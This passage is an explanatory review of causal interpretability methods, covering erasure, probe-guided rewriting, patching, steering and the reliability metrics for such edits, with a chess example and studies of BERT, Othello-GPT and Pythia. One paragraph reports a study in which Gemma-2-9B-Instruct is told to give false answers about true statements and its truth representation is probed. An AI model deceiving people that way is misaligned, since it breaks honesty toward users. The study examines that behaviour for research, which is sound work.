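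*Rewriting* sets the score to a chosen value s instead of zero:

h_new = h + (s − wᵀh) w / (wᵀw)

To change the score from −2 to 2, we add 4w and get (2, 1), which the probe reads as "pawn". A nonlinear probe has no single direction to move along, so researchers change the activation in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the probe's loss for the new value.

*Patching* replaces the whole activation with one from another input. Suppose the network handles the pawn correctly in a different game, where its activation is (1, 1.75). The score is again 0.6 + 1.4 = 2. But patching also changes the component at right angles to w, measured along (0.8, −0.6), from 1 to −0.25, whereas rewriting left it at 1. If that component encodes the piece on another square, patching has changed the encoding of that square as well. Patching does have the advantage of using an activation that the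 network really produced, while rewriting may create one unlike any that it produces.

### Erasing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used iterative null-space projection to test which grammatical properties BERT needs for predicting words. They erased one property at a time from BERT's final activations and passed the result to the layer that picks the word. Any damage to an activation might make predictions worse, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions. BERT could see the words it had to predict, and before any edit it got 94% of them right. All figures except the number of directions are in per cent:

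| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
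| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A linear probe could identify where phrases began and ended, but erasing that information did not hurt word prediction. Erasing part-of-speech information did far more harm than removing random directions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

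The largest drop, for grammatical relations, is weaker evidence than its size suggests. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them destroys nearly everything, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the edited network and retrained its prediction layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3% with the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 73.8% with grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had evidently removed other information too.

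BERT is trained to predict words that are hidden from it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, its accuracy before any edit was about 57%. Erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and erasing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5 points. Erasing random directions instead lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points, respectively. BERT therefore seems to make some use of phrase boundaries in the task it was trained for, even though the first experiment suggested that it made none.

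The mistakes also fit the erased property. On hidden words, erasing the 12 tags lowered BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". A noun can often be guessed from the topic of the sentence, while guessing a conjunction depends much more on grammar. General damage to the activations explains this pattern less well, because removing random directions lowered accuracy on conjunctions only to 73%.

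Erasure can also show which layers matter most to the output. When the words were visible, probes read the 12 tags with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but erasing the tags did the most damage at layer 11. When the words were hidden, erasing the tags did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read them accurately only towards the last layers. Someone who picks the layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore be studying information that has little effect on the output.

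For the pawn on e5, erasure could show that the network generally uses information about the square, but not which value the network takes the activation to indicate in one game. To find that out, researchers have to write a particular value into the activation.

### Writing a false disc into Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* changed single squares in Othello-GPT's internal board. Each test case consisted of an unfinished game, a square and a new value for that square, such as black in place of white. The edit used the study's nonlinear probes. With x for the activation after the latest move, p_θ for the probe, B′ for the board with the changed square and L for the probe's loss, each step was

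x′ ← x − α ∂L(p_θ(x), B′) / ∂x

where α sets the size of the step. The steps continued until the probe read the new board.

Editing one layer was not enough. In an example from the paper, the probe read the original disc again in the next layer, because that layer still had access to information from earlier moves that the edit had not changed. The experiment therefore edited the activation at the latest move in each layer in turn, from the fourth to the eighth and last. After a few layers, the network stopped restoring the original disc. Similarly, if researchers wrote "pawn" into a single layer of a chess network, later layers might restore a false "empty", so one failed edit would not show that the activation was irrelevant.

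To measure the edit's effect, the study compared the N legal moves on the changed board with the network's N most probable moves. It counted an error for each illegal move among the network's N and for each legal move missing from them. The network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors per board before the edit and 0.12 after it, both judged against the changed board. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so a board with any errors has at least two, and an average of 0.12 means that at most 6% of boards had any.

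These figures come from 1,000 boards that could arise in legal play. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The impossible boards are better evidence because the network cannot have memorised which moves follow them, so it must have worked out the moves from the edited board.

Every edit made the network's representation of a disc false, because the game record still implied the original disc. The experiment therefore shows that when this network represents the board falsely, it predicts moves that are legal on the false board. It also supports the probes, since edits guided by them changed the output as their readings implied.

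The same edits can show which squares a move depends on. Researchers change one square at a time and record how much the probability of the move falls. In the version of Othello-GPT trained on random legal games, the squares with large effects were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the version trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about strategy. For an illegal chess move, the same method would indicate which squares to check for a false value.

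### Rhymes at the end of a line

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used patching to find where language models store the rhyme they are about to use. Ma and Rui gave the models the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", so the next line should end in a rhyme for "fright". They also used linear probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at earlier positions. In the largest models of three families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), the probes predicted the word clearly better from the line break than from the start of the second line.

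Ma and Rui then ran each model on a line ending in "fear", saved an activation, and substituted it for the matching activation in the run with "fright". If the model used the information at that position, its second line should now rhyme with "fear". They tested five pairs of lines, with 20 completions for each.

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Patching that position at layer 33 gave the new rhyme in 63% of completions (95% interval 48% to 78%). Patching the rhyme word itself had a strong effect until about layer 30, then its effect fell as that of patching the line break rose. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads that bring information from the rhyme word to the line break. In the other 13 models, patching the line break had little or no effect, and all but the smallest changed their rhyme when the patch was at the rhyme word instead.

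Patching one layer might fail because later layers restore the original rhyme, as Othello-GPT restored its discs. Ma and Rui therefore also replaced the activations at all layers of a position at once. At the line break, this produced the new rhyme in 67% of completions for Gemma-3-27B, 1% for Qwen3-32B and 2% for Llama-3.1-70B. At the rhyme word, the figures were 85%, 76% and 75%. Patching in an all-zero vector or an activation from a sentence about the weather almost never produced the new rhyme, so disturbing the model was not enough to produce it.

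If a probe at the line break in Llama-3.1-70B gives the wrong rhyme and the model then fails to rhyme, the false reading is very unlikely to explain the failure, because replacing everything at that position hardly affects the rhyme. The model seems to get the rhyme from the earlier rhyme word instead. Replacing everything supports this conclusion better than an edit along the probe's direction could, because it also replaces information that the probe ignores. The test used only five pairs of lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

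### Good readings and weak control

*Steering*, a simple form of rewriting, adds a direction to an activation to change the output. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested whether directions that are good for reading also work for steering. The experiment covered four kinds of task and six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from different stages of training. It used eight snapshots of each size. At every size, probes read the target property almost perfectly from the first snapshot on, with an AUROC of at least 0.990. The models' own answers improved much later. In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the AUROC of the answer scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over training.

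Xun then added each probe's direction to the activation and compared the effect on the answer with that of random directions of the same size. In 43 of 48 combinations of model size and snapshot, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random average. In four of the other five, all early in training, it went the wrong way. If steering had no effect, we would expect about two of the 48 to fall outside that range by chance, so these five are not strong evidence of an effect.

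The probes' near-perfect reading is open to doubt. At the first snapshot, several models answered little better than chance, so the probes may have picked up something simple in the wording of the prompts. Probing an untrained network would be a good check, but the snapshots begin at step 1,000. The steering result is also narrow, as Xun accepts, because the edit adds one direction at one place. A probe's weights only have to separate the classes, and the direction that best separates them may not be the one along which the network's activations differ. A smaller experiment on OLMo-2, another family of models, showed the same pattern more weakly.

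Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, used a different kind of direction. They studied the realization effect, which is people's tendency to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as shares that have dropped in value, than after they have sold the shares and made the loss final. To get the direction, they averaged the activations of Gemma 3 4B at layer 18 over prompts with final outcomes and subtracted the average over matching prompts with open outcomes. In 91.1% of 756 new pairs, the prompt with the final outcome scored higher along this direction.

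Steering along the direction had no consistent effect on the model's choices. The prompts asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. At all five strengths, the median change in both answers was zero. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way the edit pushed, so even these small changes did not match the direction's expected effect.

This may be because there was little for the edit to control. Within matched pairs, differences in the score were almost uncorrelated (0.07) with differences in the wager. As a check, Walsh and Barkett also had the model classify each outcome as final or still on paper. Without steering, it was right 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. Steering towards "final" raised the share of "final" answers from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%. Some of the prompts repeated the instructions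 by mistake, which makes this check less reliable. But if the edit barely changes answers to a direct question about the property, it is not surprising that it fails to change wagers. Editing other layers or positions might give a different result.

Xun and Walsh and Barkett found that probe directions had little control over the output, but Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, started from one that does affect it. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give false answers about whether statements were true, and probed layer 20 for whether each statement was actually true. Projecting out the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers. They then looked for the parts of the activation that caused this effect.

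For that they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large collection. This one had 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and also by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature. Then they removed 16 features at a time by subtracting their contributions from the activation:

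| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting how active each feature is | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features closest to the probe's direction changed its score three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. A large change in a probe's score therefore doesn't guarantee a large change in what the network does. The paper's title overstates its results, though, because the probe's direction as a whole had a clear effect, and so did the features that contributed most to the probe's score. It would be a mistake to pick features only by how closely their directions align with the probe's.

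The changed answers did not become more accurate either. In a separate run on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Most of this imbalance is because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements. But the edit changed 12% of the "True" answers and only 4% of the "False" ones, so it did push towards "False", and an edit that pushes every answer the same way can correct some errors by luck.

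### Repairing a failure and reproducing it

If the network's activation misrepresents e5 as empty, editing the activation to represent a pawn there should correct the output. Harding's definition centres on this test. Editing the activation to represent e5 as empty in a similar game that the network handles correctly should reproduce the failure.

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) tested repair on grammar in an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word and updates its internal state at each step. The task was to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject, even when another noun came between them, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". The LSTM chose the correct form in 78.1% of ordinary test sentences and 70.7% of nonsense sentences with the same structure.

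Probes read whether the verb should be singular or plural. In one part of the second layer, their accuracy averaged 91% in sentences where the network chose the right verb and 65% where it chose the wrong one. This gap was present from the subject onwards, before any distracting noun. In the sentences with wrong verbs, accuracy fell below chance after a distracting noun. That seems to fit states that encoded the wrong number better than states that had lost the information, although Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the information was no longer there.

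Giulianelli and colleagues then used the probes to edit the network's states just after the subject, and reported a large increase in accuracy. This is good evidence that the network uses what the probes read. It doesn't prove that the original states were false, because the edit supplies the right answer, which would also improve the accuracy of a network with no information about the subject's number.

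Erasure could help separate these cases. If the activation in the rook game stands for "empty", erasing the information about e5 should alone make e1e7 somewhat less likely, because the false value is gone. If the activation carries no usable information about e5, erasing should change little, and only writing in "pawn" should make the move less likely. This assumes that a score of zero is neutral for the network as well as for the probe, which researchers could check in games where the network is right.

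For the full test, researchers would collect many games in which the probe reads "empty" for an occupied square and the network then moves through it. They would match each with a game at a similar stage where both the reading and the moves are right. The edits in the two groups should be equally large, and several outputs should change together, such as the probabilities of e1e7 and e5e6, while moves elsewhere stay about the same. Random edits of the same size, and edits to squares that don't matter to the move, would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the network. Writing "empty" into the correct games also provides the positive control that a failed repair needs. There are four main outcomes:

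| Writing "pawn" into failed games | Writing "empty" into correct games | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the outputs | Produces the same illegal moves | The activation misrepresented the square, or carried no usable information about it |
| Changes nothing | Produces the same illegal moves | The fault is not in this activation: the probe misread it, later layers misused it, or the false value came from another position |
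| Repairs the outputs | Changes nothing | The edit helped in some other way, or the network has a second source of information in the correct games |
| Changes nothing | Changes nothing | The edit missed what the network uses, so the test says nothing about the reading |

The work described above provides little direct evidence from cases where the network failed. Giulianelli and colleagues tried to correct a network's mistakes, while the Othello-GPT edits put false values into games that the network had handled correctly. Those are the two halves of the test, but they were carried out on different networks and properties. The 2026 studies of rhyme, risk and training snapshots did not select cases where the network had failed.

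Othello-GPT would be a convenient place to combine the halves. The version trained on championship games offers more failures to repair, because its top prediction is illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the version trained on random games. But the same study's best nonlinear probes were wrong about 9.4% of the championship network's squares, so many of the false readings would probably be decoding errors, and writing in the true value would not correct the illegal moves that accompany them.

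## How far interventions can be trusted

Each verdict on the rook game depends on the edit having changed only the network's representation of e5. If an edit changes too little, a real misrepresentation can look like a decoding error. If it also changes something else, the output can improve even though the network already represented e5 correctly. Researchers have found both kinds of mistake in tasks where they knew the correct answer.

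### Erasing something the network needs

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, used a task in which a model takes two sentences that differ in one noun phrase and predicts whether the first implies the second. The answer depends on two known properties: how the two phrases are related in meaning, and how the rest of the sentence affects the direction of implication. "Some dogs bark" implies "some animals bark", but with "no" in place of "some", the second sentence implies the first.

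They used iterative null-space projection to erase each property from the models' final activations, then passed the result to the models' own classifiers. These are the results for a version of RoBERTa that got 79.8% of the pairs right before any edit, in per cent:

| Erased | Linear probe before | Linear probe after | Model's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | 80.6 | 40.2 | 79.9 |
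| Effect of the rest of the sentence | 87.7 | 41.4 | 79.7 |
| Both properties together | 64.5 | 20.5 | 80.1 |
| The correct answer itself | 78.1 | 40.6 | 78.2 |

The last row shows that the erasure failed, so we can't conclude, as the usual logic of erasure would suggest, that this model uses neither property. After the edit, a linear probe's accuracy in predicting the correct answer was only 40.6%, while the model's classifier reached 78.2% from the same activations. The activations still contained information that the probes did not detect. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the edit removed too few dimensions and left copies of the information in the others. The edit worked better on another version of RoBERTa, where erasing the correct answer lowered accuracy by 16.5 points.

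Comparing the edit with random ones did not expose the failure, because removing a few random directions had no effect either. Rozanova and colleagues therefore reversed the edit, keeping only the directions that the probes had found and adding them one by one. Accuracy rose much faster with the directions for the correct answer, or for both properties together, than with random directions. It rose nearly as fast with those for the relation between the phrases, but those for the rest of the sentence did not do much better than random ones. The random results varied widely, and three random directions were sometimes enough to restore the model's full accuracy, so a single random control can make a relevant property look irrelevant.

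A simpler edit, *ablation*, switches off a single unit, meaning one number in the activation. Linear probes tend to rank highest the units that respond mainly to one class. But when *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) ablated such units, the network's performance dropped only slightly, and only in some cases. A unit useful to a probe may therefore matter little to the network, or other units may carry the same information.

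The apparent effect of an intervention also depends on which output is measured. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that ablating one unit that responded to beds made an image network trained to recognise places much worse at recognising places with beds. Overall accuracy can hide such an effect. If a network distinguishes 100 equally common classes, destroying its ability to recognise one of them lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

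*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites a study in which ablating units one at a time suggested that class-specific units were no more important than others, but ablating many together suggested that they helped slightly. We would expect this if some units can substitute for others. Later layers can also undo an intervention, as when Othello-GPT restored a disc that researchers had changed in only one layer. *Causal Interventions*, a set of online notes, recommends removing a suspected backup together with the target, but this only rules out backups that researchers have thought of.

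### A good direction for reading can be a bad one for editing

Even a perfect probe can supply a poor direction for an edit. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) discusses the result that a linear decoder of brain activity can give a large weight to a feature that doesn't carry the signal and a small weight to one that does.

Suppose an activation contains two numbers, e + n and n, where e is +1 if there is a pawn on e5 and −1 if the square is empty, and n measures something unrelated to e5. Subtracting the second number from the first gives e exactly, so a perfect linear probe has weights (1, −1). The second number has as large a weight as the first, although it carries no information about e5 alone.

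Editing the activation along the probe's weights to change the reading from "empty" to "pawn" adds (1, −1) to it. In a real game, putting a pawn on e5 would add (2, 0). The edited activation is the one the network would produce for a pawn on e5 *and* a value of n lower by 1. The edit has therefore also changed an unrelated property, even though the probe never makes a mistake.

In this example, the difference between the average activations for "pawn" and "empty" is (2, 0) if n has the same average in both groups, so edits based on class averages can be more precise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports that mean projection and LEACE remove information in a more targeted way than iterative null-space projection. Mean projection removes the direction between the class averages, while LEACE makes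 the smallest change that stops linear probes from reading the property. Neither method solves the problem if n tends to be higher when there is a pawn on e5, because the averages then differ in n as well.

### Probes that rely on a correlated property

A probe will use a correlated property if that makes it more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on one even when the target's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

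The reason is that training often favours a wide margin, meaning a large distance between the probe's boundary and the nearest training examples. Suppose p is positive when the activation represents a pawn on e5 and negative when it represents an empty square. A second number, s, is positive early in the game and negative late in the game. The probe trains on four positions:

| Position | p | s | p + s |
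|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn, early | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pawn, late | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Empty, late | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Empty, early | −3 | 1 | −2 |

A probe that uses only p classifies all four positions correctly, and the nearest positions are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that uses p + s also classifies all four correctly, but every position is 2/√2, or about 1.41, from its boundary, so training for the widest margin picks the second probe. The proof covers every case in which the correlated property separates the classes among the examples closest to the clean probe's boundary, as s does here. It assumes that the two properties occupy separate dimensions of the activation.

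If researchers erase the direction of p + s, the first and third positions both become (0, 0). A network that used only the stage of the game could no longer tell them apart. Its performance would fall, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it had been using e5.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers trained on data where the property to be erased never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it and erasing it should have had no effect. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". Repeated projections reduced this classifier to guessing whenever negation was correlated with contradiction in the data used for erasing. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

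Stopping earlier did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, a classifier had to detect number words, and the projections were meant to erase sentence length. When the two labels agreed in 80% of examples and the projections stopped as accuracy began to fall, changing the sentence length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. The projections had made the classifier more dependent on length than before.

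Ravfogel, who led the work on *Null It Out*, accepts that one can construct such cases but says the methods are effective in practice. The experiments on real sentences and tweets make it hard to accept that this is true in general. But in the contradiction task, performance did not fall to chance when the two labels were uncorrelated, so the danger depends heavily on the probe's training data.

Kumar and colleagues also propose a score for how much a classifier relies on a correlated property. It uses only the examples in which the usual correlation is broken, such as late positions with a pawn on e5 and early positions without one:

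spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy on these examples) / (accuracy of a clean classifier on them)|

Researchers train the clean classifier on data in which the correlated property has a single value. If a board probe gets 60% of these positions right and the clean classifier gets 90%, the score is 0.33. Researchers can calculate this score before using the probe to guide an edit. They can also apply the edit to a network known not to use the property, where it should change nothing.

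### Measuring the edit itself

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring what an edit changed inside the network before looking at its effect on the output. One set of probes guides the edit, and a separately trained set, called *validation probes*, checks it. *Completeness* measures how fully the edit changed the target property, and *specificity* (which the paper calls selectivity) measures how little it changed other properties.

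Both use the total variation distance, TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For an edit that writes in a new value, completeness is

C = 1 − TV(target probabilities after the edit, goal)

where the goal gives the new value a probability of 1. For erasing, the goal is to make all k possible values equally likely, and the formula rescales the distance so that C still runs from 0 to 1:

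C = 1 − k/(k − 1) × TV(target probabilities after the edit, equal probabilities)

Specificity compares the validation probe's probabilities for another property before and after the edit:

S = 1 − TV(after, before) / m

Here m is the largest distance that was possible from the starting probabilities. The combined score, *reliability*, is the harmonic mean of the two:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

Suppose an edit writes "pawn" into e5, and the validation probe then gives "pawn" a probability of 0.9, so C is 0.9. The same edit lowers the probability that d4 is occupied from 0.8 to 0.6. The distance is 0.2 and m is 0.8, so S is 0.75 and R is 0.82. Doing nothing would make S equal to 1, but if the validation probe still gave "pawn" a probability of only 0.1, R would be 0.18. The ordinary average of C and S would be 0.55, which is far too high a score for doing nothing.

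In the experiment, a model had to choose the right verb form in sentences from Wikipedia, such as "locks" rather than "lock" after "the boy with the keys". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"). The other property was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"), which should not affect the choice. The validation probes were trained on 40% of the sentences and the probes that guided the edits on another 40%, with the remaining 20% used as test data. Canby and colleagues balanced the validation probes' training data so that the two properties were uncorrelated, to guard against the problem Kumar and colleagues described.

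They compared six methods. Iterative null-space projection and RLACE erase linear information. AlterRep rewrites the value by moving the activation to the other side of linear probes' boundaries. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack follow the gradients of a nonlinear probe to write in a new value. These are the highest reliability scores for each method at the final layer:

| Method | Type | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
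|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection | Linear erasing | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| RLACE | Linear erasing | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | not tested | not tested |
| AlterRep | Linear rewriting | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear rewriting | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| PGD | Nonlinear rewriting | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | not tested | not tested |
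| AutoAttack | Nonlinear rewriting | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | not tested | not tested |

Nonlinear rewriting was the most reliable method at every layer of every model, except BERT's last three layers, where AlterRep did better. Linear validation probes ranked the methods in much the same order as nonlinear ones, which suggests that the ranking isn't simply due to nonlinear probes favouring nonlinear edits.

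The evidence on erasing and rewriting is more mixed. An earlier version of the study, based on BERT, concluded that erasing was far less reliable than rewriting. In the final version, null-space projection, an erasing method, beats AlterRep, a rewriting method, on all three Pythia models, by 0.24 on the 1.4-billion-parameter one. The comparison included no nonlinear erasing method, so the high scores for nonlinear rewriting may come more from nonlinearity than from rewriting.

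With every method, stronger edits were more complete but less specific. More complete edits generally had larger effects on the choice of verb, but in Pythia-160M the nonlinear edits had their largest effects at strengths above the one where they were most reliable. At those higher strengths, they were nearly complete but disturbed the other noun's number much more. Choosing the strength that changes the output most therefore tends to produce an edit that is too strong. Researchers should use validation probes to set the strength before looking at the output.

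### What the validation probes can miss

A high reliability score reflects only the properties that researchers check. Canby and colleagues measured specificity for one other property, so an edit could score 1 even if it disrupted the verb's tense. They deliberately chose a simple task and propose harder ones for future work.

Validation probes are not trained on edited activations, so they may misread an edited activation that is unlike any from a real input, just as a probe for a world model may misread a badly wrong prediction. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are particularly risky because they were first developed to fool classifiers with small changes. A separate validation probe guards against a change that fools only the probe guiding the edit, but it may share that probe's weaknesses. Researchers can compare the size of edited activations with that of natural ones, but an activation of normal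 size can still be an unnatural combination of values.

Like other probes trained on true labels, validation probes may fail to report the value a network encodes when that value is incorrect. Canby and colleagues say that a validation probe should report the encoded value even then. But their probes had few such cases to learn from, since BERT chose the right verb in 98.6% of test sentences before any edit.

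A method that needs no probe avoids some of these problems but creates another. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, point out that a probe's boundary may not match the way the model uses a property. Their edit instead follows the gradient of

(score of the desired next word) − (score of the original next word)

with respect to the activation. On two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, it had higher reliability than earlier methods under Canby and colleagues' measures.

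Although this is an effective way to change an output, it reveals little about why the output was wrong. In the rook game, it would raise the score of a legal move and lower that of e1e7. A large enough edit would do this even if the network had represented e5 correctly, because the edit supplies the right answer directly. At the final layer, the gradient is just the difference between the output weights of the two words. Validation probes may not reveal the problem either, since a push from "is" to "are" can also register as a change from singular to plural.

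### A repair that works for the wrong reason

Judging a probe-guided edit with the same probe is circular. Researchers change the activation until the probe reads "pawn", so that reading is guaranteed whatever the probe measures. If the network's move also improves, something along the probe's direction affects the move. But this may be a property that is only correlated with the one the probe is meant to detect, so the improvement doesn't show that the probe is correct.

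Suppose that in the rook game p = 1, meaning there is a pawn on e5, and s = −3, meaning it is very late in the game. The later layers use p to determine whether e5 is occupied, so they have the correct value. They produce the illegal move because they have learned long rook moves badly. The probe uses p + s, which is −2, so it wrongly outputs "empty".

To change the probe's score to 2, researchers add 2 to both numbers, which gives p = 3 and s = −1. The network now treats the game as if it were at an earlier stage, when rooks move less and pawns move more. The probability of e1e7 falls from 12% to 3%, and that of the pawn move e5e6 rises from 4% to 8%. We would expect both changes if the edit had restored a missing pawn.

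The matching test on games that the network handles correctly can fail in the same way. Writing "empty" into those games also makes the stage later, so rook moves become more likely, including illegal ones. The results then fit the first row of the earlier table, where the likeliest explanation was misrepresentation or missing information. Other controls give these results:

| Control | Result | Does it reveal the mistake? |
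|---|---|---|
| Random edits of the same size | e1e7 stays near 12% | No |
| A second probe, trained on different games from the same source | Changes from "empty" to "pawn" | No |
| A probe trained on games where e5 is occupied equally often at every stage | Reads "pawn" before and after the edit | Yes |
| The probability of e7, given that the rook on e1 moves | 60% before and after the edit | Yes |
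| An edit to s alone | e1e7 falls to 3% | Yes |

Random edits fail here because few random directions in an activation with hundreds of dimensions will change the stage of the game much. The second probe fails because its training games contain the same correlation as the first probe's. Training it on separate games protects against memorisation and chance, but not against a bias that both sets of games share.

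The probe trained on balanced games and the edit to s both reveal the mistake, but researchers have to suspect the stage of the game before they can use either. Without that suspicion, they can still check the probability of e7, given a move by the rook on e1. If the edit had restored a missing pawn, the rook could go no further than e4, and this probability should have dropped to almost zero. Instead, the network became less likely to move the rook at all but, when it did, chose e7 just as often. This control would still miss a correlated property that affects where the rook goes, such as whether an opponent's piece on e7 is defended.

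Patching in an activation from another game can avoid using the probe's direction, but the result then depends on which game is chosen. An activation from an early game with a pawn on e5 would also carry over the early stage, and so correct the move for the same wrong reason. One from an equally late game would leave the representations of both e5 and the stage roughly unchanged. The illegal move would then probably remain, which would suggest that the error arises in the later layers. Researchers can match the games on every property they suspect matters and repeat the patch with many games, so that accidental differences vary from one to the next.

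At a late layer, even a well-matched activation may encode the legal move that the network was about to play in the other game. Patching it in would supply that move directly, much as Khorasani and colleagues' edit does. Researchers can test for this by choosing other games in which the network's move would be impossible in the original position. If the patch repairs the representation of e5, the network should play a move that is legal in the original position instead of the one from the other game.
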